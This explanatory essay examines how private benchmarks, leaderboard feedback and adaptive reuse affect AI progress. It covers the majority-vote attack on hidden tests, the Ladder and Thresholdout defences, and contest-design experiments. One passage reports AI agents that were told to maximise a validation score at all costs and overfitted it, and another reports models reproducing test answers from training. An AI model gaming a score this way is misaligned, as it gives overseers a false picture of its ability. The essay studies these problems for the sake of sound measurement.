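# How benchmark secrecy and evaluation design affect the pace of AI capability development

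## What a private benchmark hides, and what "pace" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. A program checks the model's answers against a key, and the score is the percentage correct. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and rival engineers read them to see who is ahead.

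Early benchmarks for language models were mostly public, answers included. This worked less well once developers began training models on much of the internet, because the answers were online too. Some benchmark builders responded by keeping their questions or answers private, mainly to get scores they could trust. But engineers also use benchmarks as targets, and a hidden target may affect research differently from a public one. What builders hide might therefore change how fast AI systems improve, as well as how well anyone can measure that improvement.

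### Training, validation and test data

Researchers who build a machine learning model normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. The researchers train several versions this way, with different settings, then score each one on the validation data and keep the best. They use the test data only after making that choice, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on examples that played no part in making it.

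A model can score well on examples it trained on by memorizing them, so test examples have to be kept out of training. Validation scores also mislead, even though the model never trained on the validation examples. When developers compare many versions of a model, the one that scores best was probably a bit lucky on those particular examples, so its score tends to be too high. A test therefore gives an unbiased estimate only while nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between versions. If a developer checks a benchmark every week and keeps whichever changes raise the score, the benchmark has become validation data, even if it is still called a test.

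METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, follows this division. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where they choose the software that gives the model its tools and fix spurious failures. The published result comes from six runs at each task in a separate, larger set.

### What a builder can hide, and from whom

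Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, draw a useful line between a benchmark's content and its design. Content is the actual questions, the answer keys and the rules for computing the score. Design is what the builders mean the test to measure, and their evidence that it does so. (They would hide the content and publish the design.)

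A benchmark's builder can hide some parts of it and publish others. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, hides almost nothing, and anyone can read its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, bases its SEAL rankings on unpublished questions. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types in any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one. The site has no fixed list of questions to memorise, but the formula that turns votes into a ranking is public, so a developer can still tune a model to win votes. The US standards institute NIST keeps the images for its face recognition tests private, often even after an evaluation is over, but publishes detailed results.

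Results can stay secret too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A benchmark's builder may also not disclose who has seen the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether two scores on it are comparable.

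A private benchmark may be closed to the public, to rival developers, or to the developer whose model is being tested, but not necessarily to all three. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is closed to the public, but OpenAI, which paid for much of it, has most of the problems and their solutions, so the benchmark is at most partly private for OpenAI. A private test in the stricter sense, also called a held-out test, is one whose questions or answers the tested developers do not have.

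It is hard to keep questions from a developer because they still have to reach the model. Many commercial models run only on their makers' servers, so testers have to send every question there, and the company can log what arrives. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where questions also stay confidential but candidates leave remembering few of them. A server log can keep every question. A hidden test run this way is semi-private because the questions pass through the developer's servers, even though the developer never receives a copy of the test.

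Some evaluators use partial remedies. NIST has vendors submit their algorithms, so it doesn't have to send them the images. Scale AI blocks models that may already have been exposed to its prompts. For open-weight models, METR looks for a hosting company that retains no data, because some of METR's tasks are private.

### The split test

Kaggle, a website that runs data analysis contests, normally splits the test items into two parts to guard against lucky winners. Contestants upload predictions for all the items without knowing which part each item belongs to. During the contest, the site scores one part and shows a running ranking. At the end, it scores the other part, and that ranking decides who wins.

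The second part matters because a top score in the running ranking can come from luck. Suppose contestants upload 100 entries, each with a 70% chance of getting any given item right, and the running ranking uses 100 items. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), so the luckiest entry will typically score around 81%. On the unseen items, it should drop back to about 70%.

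The running ranking is still useful because it tells contestants roughly how they are doing. But it also invites hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a system, checking its score and keeping the changes that raise it. Contestants can't do this with the final part because nobody sees a score on it until no more changes are possible. Most rankings of commercial models have no such closing date. A developer can get a score on the hidden test, use it to guide its next model and then take the test again. Even the hidden part is therefore open to adaptive reuse, which means many attempts at the same test, each shaped by earlier scores.

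### Pace, and two ways to measure it

Pace here means how quickly capability gains arrive. A capability gain is an improvement that also shows on new tasks of the same kind, whereas a score gain is a rise on one test that may not carry over to new tasks. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Its results on the older problems alone would have suggested a skill that it apparently lacked.

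In most writing on AI trends, "acceleration" means that a curve has become steeper. Saying that a benchmark caused acceleration is a stronger claim, because it means that capability gains arrived earlier than they would have without the benchmark. A steeper curve alone cannot establish this, since we cannot observe the same years without the benchmark.

A single benchmark is a poor way to track pace over many years, because nearly every model fails it when it is new and nearly every model passes it a few years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale. It assumes that each model has a single capability number θ and that each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which governs how fast scores rise as models improve. The expected score is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve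 running from 0 to 1. The method estimates all the θ, b and a values together from published scores. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two more units of capability raise the score to 88%, but another two raise it only to 98%. Because scores barely rise near the top, the method needs harder benchmarks as models improve.

Epoch AI maintains a running version of this, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The index is harder to inflate than any single benchmark, but it can still be inflated because it is built entirely from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues concede that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it across the board. Doing so on many benchmarks at once would raise the index.

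METR's time horizon rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

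A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model works alone. On tasks it can do, the model is usually several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code.

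### What the trends show

Both measures have been rising faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models' results. It found that progress had sped up on three of four metrics, namely the index, the time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests. On those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one, two to three times steeper, for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth metric, built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no change of slope. WeirdML allows a model only five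 attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools.

In January, METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. METR's older tasks gave no reliable readings above 16 hours, and the November update added tasks that would take people far longer. The update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

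It is less clear how far this extends beyond checkable work. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

There is also a dispute about the measures themselves. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, and that without such units "faster" has no firm meaning. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports this concern with a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, in which tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth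 while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range may thus be an artifact of the measure. This would not explain fast doubling at horizons of many hours, where models are now.

Errors in the human timings have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

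A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI, and found the benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times too long. The calculation converts index scores into time horizons before comparing them, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. A large gap is still plausible, since METR itself reports that models do worse on messier tasks.

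The speed-up is probably real for programming and mathematics, but neither Epoch AI nor METR isolates how much of it benchmarks caused. Around the time the slope changed, developers also began using much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and letting models compute for longer before answering. More recently, AI systems have been helping with the research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate and attributed most of the increase to this help. The uncertainty is wide, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The fastest gains also came in fields where a program can check the answers. Automatic checking makes it easy both to build benchmarks and to apply reinforcement learning, so the two tend to appear together, and a trend line can't separate their effects.

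### Four channels

To get further one has to ask how a test could change the pace at all. There are four plausible channels.

Publishing a hard, well-defined problem as a benchmark can draw many teams to work on it and let them compare methods. Truong and colleagues credit public benchmarks with rapid progress and cite GLUE, a collection of language tasks on which models neared the maximum score within a year of its launch. But scores would have risen in much the same way if researchers had only been fitting their systems to GLUE.

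A team that has changed its training recipe can also use a benchmark score to learn within hours or days whether the change helped. Without a score, the team may spend months on an idea that does nothing.

Topping a benchmark ranking also brings a company attention and investment, and the money buys chips and staff. An inflated score can do the same if investors believe it.

Finally, a benchmark supplies training material. Developers may train on its questions, by accident or on purpose, or produce thousands of similar tasks and train on those. If a program can check the answers, developers can use the tasks directly for reinforcement learning.

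Secrecy should affect these channels unequally. Hiding the questions removes the most direct training material, but developers who see their scores still get some feedback, and a published description or a few sample questions may be enough to direct their effort. Investment could even increase, because a score on a hidden test is easier to believe. Hiding the results keeps rivals and investors from learning anything from them, but a developer that has the results can still use them.

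## How much a hidden test gives away through its scores

A contestant can work out hidden answers from scores alone. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no items and the organiser reports exactly how many each submission gets right. The contestant submits any sheet of answers, changes the first answer and submits again. If the score rises by one, the new answer is correct, and if it falls by one, the old answer was. Repeating this for each remaining item reveals the whole key after 501 submissions.

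Ordinary adaptive reuse leaks answers in a similar way, but more slowly and usually by accident. When a change raises the score, the developer can't tell how much of the rise is luck on those particular items, so the next version keeps the lucky gains along with any real improvement. The result is overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of one set of items and does worse on new ones.

### The majority-vote attack

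*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at the task and works even when the organiser rounds the scores. Suppose an attacker submits 200 random answer sheets to the same 500-item test. Each should get about 250 items right, but chance typically moves a sheet about nine items up or down. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the attacker reverses every answer on it, so 241 right becomes 259 right. All 200 sheets are then slightly better than chance, averaging about 51.8% right.

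The attacker then makes a final sheet from the majority answer on each item. On average about 103.6 of the 200 votes on an item are correct, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the majority is right about 69% of the time. For k sheets and n items, the expected score is roughly Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Simply keeping the best of the 200 sheets would give about 56%. On fresh items the majority sheet gets 50%, like any other guess. (Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 64% here.)

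Hiding the questions does not prevent this. An attacker can submit programs that answer any question with an arbitrary yes or no based on its text, and a majority vote among 200 such programs is itself a program. The attacker needs to know only whether each submission scored above half.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a Kaggle-style contest with 12,000 items, 4,000 of which counted towards the running ranking. The more random answer sheets they submitted, the more the running ranking overstated the accuracy of the final sheet, which stayed at chance on the other 8,000 items.

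### Why adaptive submissions are worse

If a developer fixes all k submissions before seeing any scores, luck does little harm. A model's true score is the one it would get on an endless supply of similar items. The probability that any of the k reported scores misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test items, so the largest likely error is of order √(log k / n). With 200 submissions on 500 items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 9.5 percentage points of its true value. With 200,000 submissions, the margin is still only 12.6 points, because large errors are so rare that a thousand times as many submissions only slightly increase the largest one likely to occur.

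Once a submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach order √(k/n), because the developer can combine the slight luck of all the sheets instead of relying on one very lucky sheet. In the majority vote, the lead of the correct answer grows in proportion to k, while the scatter in the votes grows only as √k. With 2,000 random sheets instead of 200, the final sheet would score about 94%, still without any ability. To keep the error constant, an organiser who reports every score would have to increase the number of items in proportion to k, rather than log k as for fixed submissions.

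### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes only the best result so far, which is all a ranking has to show. The organiser chooses a step size η, say one percentage point. The algorithm scores each submission privately and compares the score with the best published one. If the new score is higher by more than η, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it. Otherwise it publishes the old best again, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

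With a one-point step, the published score can rise only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. The developer learns only which submissions set a record and what each record was. This leaves few enough possible histories that Blum and Hardt can apply the bound for fixed submissions to every model the developer might submit under any of them. With a suitable step size, the error in the best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the developer follows.

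They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap to this limit by adding randomness, which reduces the error to order n^(−0.4). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes eight times as many test items under the original guarantee, about 5.7 times as many under Hardt's, and four times as many at the theoretical limit.

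The Ladder works well against random sheets. Only about six of 200 random sheets will beat all those before them, even if any improvement counts, so the attacker gets about six useful signals instead of 200. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step size from the item-by-item differences between a new submission and the previous best. They reran a Kaggle contest with it, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. The few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant.

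A contestant with several accounts can weaken the protection, because each account collects its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but it requires the number of test items to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that tests many private variants of a model, as some have on Chatbot Arena, has a similar advantage.

### The reusable holdout

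The Ladder gives no score for a submission that fails to set a record. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an alternative for developers who want to check many models, including ones that are not the best. The algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set visible to the developer and a hidden holdout set.

For each model, Thresholdout computes the accuracy on the training set and the holdout set. Suppose the threshold for the difference is one percentage point and a model gets 90.0% on the training set and 89.6% on the holdout. The algorithm returns 90.0%, which the developer already knew, so the developer learns only that the two accuracies are close. If another model gets 95% on the training set and 88% on the holdout, the algorithm returns 88% plus some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget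 reaches zero, it returns no more results. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't find exactly where a model crosses it.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, meaning that replacing any single holdout item barely changes the probability of any answer. A developer can therefore learn about the general population of items but very little about particular ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of large disagreements between the two sets grows more slowly than n². Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that users don't need to understand any of this, because the interface is the same as for an ordinary holdout. For rankings, it recommends the Ladder as more accurate.

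To use Thresholdout on a language-model benchmark, the builder would have to publish a sample of items comparable to the hidden ones. Developers who trained on that sample would score higher on it than on the hidden items, and this gap would soon use up Thresholdout's budget.

### What years of reuse did to older tests

These attacks show what can happen, but researchers reused some popular tests for years with little apparent harm. The best-known case is ImageNet, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of the test with 10,000 images. They collected photographs from the same website and period as the original and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a test with tiny images in ten categories, and ran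 a decade's worth of models on both new tests.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Later models lost less than earlier ones, which suggests that heavy overfitting was not the cause. Overfitting should have hurt the later models most, because their designers had tuned against the old test for longer. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed.

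Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. Their design can't rule out an equal amount of overfitting in every model, which would have the same effect on scores as harder images. But it shows that the newer models' higher scores reflected capability gains, since the gains carried over to new images of the same kind.

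Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the site normally splits the test items at random, so neither part should be harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the running scores with the final ones in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Where there were signs of overfitting, the effect was usually below one percentage point, though the signs were more common among the top submissions.

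Their largest contest scored by accuracy drew 35,247 submissions, and its running ranking was based on 249,344 items. If one contestant had used all those submissions for the majority-vote attack on that many yes/no items, random guesses alone would have reached about 62% accuracy. In the actual contest, the running and final scores were nearly equal, even for the top tenth of submissions.

Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but all five had unusual data. Three had a running or final set of roughly 100 to 200 items, one drew all its recordings from seven people, and one did not split its items at random. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting.

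### Why the damage was mild

Blum and Hardt offer an explanation based on their own algorithm, the Ladder. Researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder, so they ignore most of the small score fluctuations that an attacker would collect.

Similarity between models probably also limits how much their scores reveal about a hidden test. Random answer sheets are independent of one another, so each score adds new information about the answer key. Real models tend to get the same items wrong, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is partly because many contestants use the same software libraries. The scores of a thousand such models therefore reveal much less than the scores of a thousand random answer sheets.

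In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) test a third idea, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description can hold little information about the quirks of particular test items. They had an AI agent, a Claude Opus model, improve machine learning systems on eight datasets, for tasks including image recognition and language modelling, over up to several hundred rounds per dataset. Another agent then summarised each winning method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, given only this summary and the training data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases.

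The scores on the reused data also stayed close to those on data that the agents never saw. Bertran and colleagues could produce overfitting only by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. For some tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce any of those 38 results.

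### Does this hold for language models?

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from tests with a single score and thousands of items. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides some direct evidence on small language models. The researchers trained 36,000 models on two image tests and three language tasks from GLUE. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and picked the best twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated the result, but often by less than the variation from dividing the data differently. When they picked every model by test score, the rankings barely changed. A team that tunes on the test still has an unfair advantage over one that doesn't. The language models had at most 142 million parameters, and 30 settings is a short search, so the result is weak evidence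 about what happens when a large company tunes one model for months.

Modern benchmarks also report many scores at once, which undermines the Ladder explanation. A model with a poor average may still be the best at mathematics, or the best for a user who cares twice as much about mathematics as about translation. Many more submissions can therefore set some kind of record, and each record gives the developer information. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) work out how many test items a benchmark needs if it must support any weighting of its criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, it grows with √k, even with the best possible algorithm. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies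 √k by ten.

They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, including two versions of HELM. Each submission was a "router", a random rule that sends some prompts to one existing model and the rest to another. A final router then took a majority vote among the routers that had done well. In one condition, attackers saw a score only when a router set a new record for the overall average. In the other, they saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task.

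When the attack received task scores, its final router came first on the reused items in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it received only the average. On HELM Lite, the figures were 99% and 1%. The final router never came first on the held-out items. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a normal development team would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

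Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, discusses benchmarks more broadly in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In his summary of the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that the lasting product of older benchmarks was their model rankings, which carried over to new datasets even though the scores did not. He expects less stable rankings from language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding some weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. This instability comes from how a benchmark combines its tasks, so it would remain even if nobody overfitted.

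Limits on feedback also fail if the model was trained on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which are trained only to predict text, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers.

### What limited reuse means for pace

A hidden test can guide real improvement as long as its reuse is limited. On ImageNet and in most Kaggle contests, developers who followed the scores built systems that also did better on new items. A test builder who returns scores after every attempt may therefore help developers improve their systems faster, even if the questions stay hidden.

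Restricting the scores may not slow the developer much either. Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of the Ladder that returned a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", instead of a numerical score. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as, or slightly better than, agents with full scores when tested on unseen data. Apparently, the methods they were choosing between differed enough that a yes or no was sufficient. Losing the numerical score would probably hinder a team more if it were looking for gains of a fraction of a point.

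With heavy reuse, feedback can start to slow real progress, because developers spend time and computing power on changes that only fit the test. It is unknown how much reuse this takes for commercial models. Allouah and Duchi think finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and then checking the gains on fresh items. A builder could make this easier by withholding all scores on a random part of the test. If the reported scores kept rising while results on the withheld part stayed flat, the feedback would no longer be producing capability gains.

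## Whether feedback on scores makes developers improve faster

A benchmark result usually shows a developer its own score and how that score compares with its rivals' scores. The developer can use its own score to decide which changes to keep. The comparison mainly affects how hard it tries. A team that learns it is just behind may work harder, but one far behind may give up, and one far ahead may relax.

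Most of the evidence comes from economists who study innovation contests, where people compete for a prize and the organiser decides what they can see.

### A contestant's own scores

Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, studied 4,294 online contests to design a company's logo. A typical contest offered a few hundred dollars and drew about 35 designers. The company could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest and didn't have to explain its ratings.

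These ratings helped designers improve. Among designers whose first design earned one star, 51% did better with their second if they had already seen the rating, compared with 26% if they hadn't. For four-star designs, the figures were 11% and 6%. But the ratings also made some designers quit, especially those who had low ratings or faced strong competition.

To weigh these effects, Gross estimated how much effort each design took and simulated contests under different rules. Rating every design produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as rating none. The number of top-rated designs barely rose when ratings affected only who stayed in the contest, but it rose almost ninefold when they only guided improvement. The best policy was to show designers their own ratings and hide everyone else's.

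Feedback is probably less useful to a machine learning team than to a designer, who can't know a client's taste without asking. The team can usually hold back some of its own data and use it to check its work.

### Kaggle with and without a leaderboard

All ordinary Kaggle contests show a public leaderboard, so they can't be used to compare contests with and without one. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, used a model and an experiment instead.

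Lemus and Marshall fitted the model to 57 contests, which had an average prize of about $30,000 and almost 900 teams each. After every submission, a contestant in the model either makes another or quits for good, depending on the effort another would take, the time left and the chance of winning, given the scores on the leaderboard. They estimated effort and ability from what real contestants did, then calculated what would have happened if contestants had seen only their own scores.

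According to the model, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% on average and the top score by 1.7%. The extra submissions came mostly from strong contestants, some of whom would otherwise have stopped too early because they thought their score was good enough. But the leaderboard lowered the top score in about a fifth of the contests. It increased submissions most where each one was expensive relative to the prize, and where strong contestants' scores varied widely, so that the lead often changed.

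The raw data also show mixed reactions. After someone clearly raised the top score, submissions fell by about 2% overall, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more. (This is partly circular, since submitting more helps a team reach the top ten.)

The model leaves out learning. Each score is a random draw from a range that depends on the contestant's fixed ability, so the model can show how a leaderboard affects effort but not whether scores help people find better methods.

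Lemus and Marshall recruited 220 students for the experiment and assigned them to 44 contests of five people. A random half of the contests had a leaderboard. The students saw the revenues of 30 restaurants and each restaurant's distance from a highway, and had to predict the revenues of ten more from distance alone. They had ten days and could submit up to ten times a day, and the winner got a $50 gift card.

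The contests without a leaderboard received 31.6 fewer submissions on average. The overall average was 23.6, which implies about 39 submissions with a leaderboard and 8 without. The top score was 0.057 lower without a leaderboard, or about 30% of the average top score.

However, students in the contests without a leaderboard received no feedback, not even their own scores. The experiment therefore compares full feedback with none, whereas the model compares seeing everyone's scores with seeing only one's own. Some of the drop in submissions is unsurprising, because one reason to submit an entry is to find out how good it is. Luck may also explain part of the difference in top scores, since the best of 39 entries will tend to be luckier than the best of 8. The experiment is good evidence that feedback makes contestants more active, but it can't separate the effect of seeing their own scores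 from that of seeing their rivals'.

### When a leaderboard lowers effort

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, isolated the effect of players knowing their standing. Two players compete over ten rounds. In each round, a player can pay $1 for a random score, which represents the quality of a new idea. The scores average 8, and large ones are rare. Whoever has the highest score at the end wins $10. Players always see their own scores, and in some contests they also see the best score so far.

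Without a leaderboard, a player should keep drawing until their best number passes 12.2. With a leaderboard, the decision depends on who is ahead. A new draw beats a score of s with probability e^(−s/8). In the last round, paying $1 for a chance at $10 is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%, so the trailing player should draw if the leader's score is below 18.4. The leader has less to gain, because another draw matters only if the rival would otherwise overtake them. Even a leader who expects the rival to draw should stop if their own score is above 6.4.

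A leaderboard can therefore change last-round effort in either direction:

| Leader's score | Trailing player's score | Effect of showing the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | The trailing player draws again instead of stopping |
| 20 | 8 | The trailing player gives up instead of drawing |
| 10 | 5 | The leader relaxes instead of drawing |

Over the whole ten-round game, the theory predicts 8.4 draws per contest without a leaderboard and 6.3 with one. When 96 students played both versions, they made 8.5 draws without the leaderboard and 7.5 with it. The average winning number was also significantly higher without the leaderboard. Hudja and colleagues repeated the experiment with 172 other students, in contests with four players and a $30 prize. The leaderboard reduced draws from 18.8 to 14.9.

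In the two-player game, much of the drop in effort came from leaders. In round six, leaders with a score of 15 or less paid for another draw 42% of the time when they didn't know they were leading, and 21% of the time when they did.

### Why the results differ

The length of the contest probably explains much of the disagreement. In a short contest, a trailing player has few chances to catch up, so even a moderate lead is discouraging. With more rounds, the trailing player gives up only when the lead is larger. Without a leaderboard, length matters much less. Under Hudja and colleagues' formula, the stopping point is 12.2 for ten rounds and never rises above 12.9, however long the contest. In theory, then, a long enough contest produces more draws with a leaderboard than without one. Most of the Kaggle contests were closer to the long case, since they ran for about three months and the stronger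 teams averaged 40 submissions each.

The effect of feedback also depends on whether contestants know that the goal is achievable. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir model a contest whose goal may be impossible. News of a rival's progress encourages contestants who doubt that the goal can be reached, but those who are already sure of this learn only that someone else is ahead. Bimpikis and colleagues find that an organiser can sometimes do best by announcing progress after a delay.

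The same reasoning suggests that the first good score on an AI benchmark that had seemed out of reach would encourage rivals more than a one-point gain on a benchmark that several models have nearly solved.

Showing developers their rivals' scores seems to have a modest effect, which can be positive or negative. The largest gains appeared in the student contests and Gross's simulations, which compared feedback with no feedback at all. This suggests that seeing its own scores affects a developer's pace more than seeing its rank, although the settings differ too much to compare the numbers directly.

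### The common task method

The best-known historical case for shared tests comes from speech recognition. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, attacked the field as unscientific, and American funding for speech and translation research shrank. In the mid-1980s the US defence research agency DARPA started a new speech programme in which all contractors worked on the same tasks with the same training data. NIST scored their systems on data it had kept back, and the contractors then met to compare results and explain their methods. NIST later ran similar evaluations in other areas, including translation and document search.

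The linguist Mark Liberman calls this the common task method and credits it with reviving the field. Funders could see what they were getting for their money, and researchers could see which ideas worked. In Liberman's account, error rates on a common task usually fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the decline comes from many small improvements.

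More broadly, the statistician David Donoho argues in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) that machine learning has succeeded mainly where researchers have systematically used a framework that combines public training data, a group of competitors and a referee who scores their systems on hidden test data. He calls this framework, together with a focus on prediction, the field's "secret sauce".

This history has no control group. DARPA introduced money, shared data, hidden tests and regular meetings at about the same time, while computers were getting faster. Since the 1970s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere had also been developing the statistical methods that came to dominate the evaluations. The nearest comparison is DARPA's earlier speech programme, from 1971 to 1976, in which contractors built systems for different tasks and the results were hard to compare. DARPA did not continue it. But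 the two programmes were about a decade apart, and better computers and methods could account for much of the difference.

Donoho's pattern also has a selection problem. Organisers can set up a common task only where data are plentiful and answers are easy to score, and machine learning would probably have done well in those areas anyway. Falling error rates don't show that feedback sped up progress either, because they would fall in the same way if the test only measured progress.

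Still, the shared tests probably helped. When every group reports results on its own data, a better method can go unnoticed for years. A common test makes it visible, and the meetings gave other groups a chance to copy it. That benefit depends on developers explaining their methods, which leading AI companies now often keep secret.

### How AI companies use their own tests

A large AI company can run its own tests as often as it likes, so it doesn't need an outside benchmark to find out whether a change has worked. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1: Building a Hill-Climbing Machine* (2026) describes this internal testing in unusual detail.

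To try out a new design, the team trains a series of models of increasing size, because improvements in small models often shrink in larger ones. It then measures each model's loss on text kept out of training. Loss is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The team fits a curve to the results of its current design,

L = A·C^(−α) + E,

where L is the loss, C is the cost of training and E is a floor that more training can't get below. From the curve it calculates how much the current design would have to spend to match the new one. If the answer is clearly more than the new design cost, the change is an improvement. Changes that the team accepts become part of the next baseline, and the process starts again.

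The choice of measure can decide which design a team chooses. In one comparison, the current design would have needed 3% more arithmetic operations to match an alternative, but only 82% of the training time. The team kept the current design.

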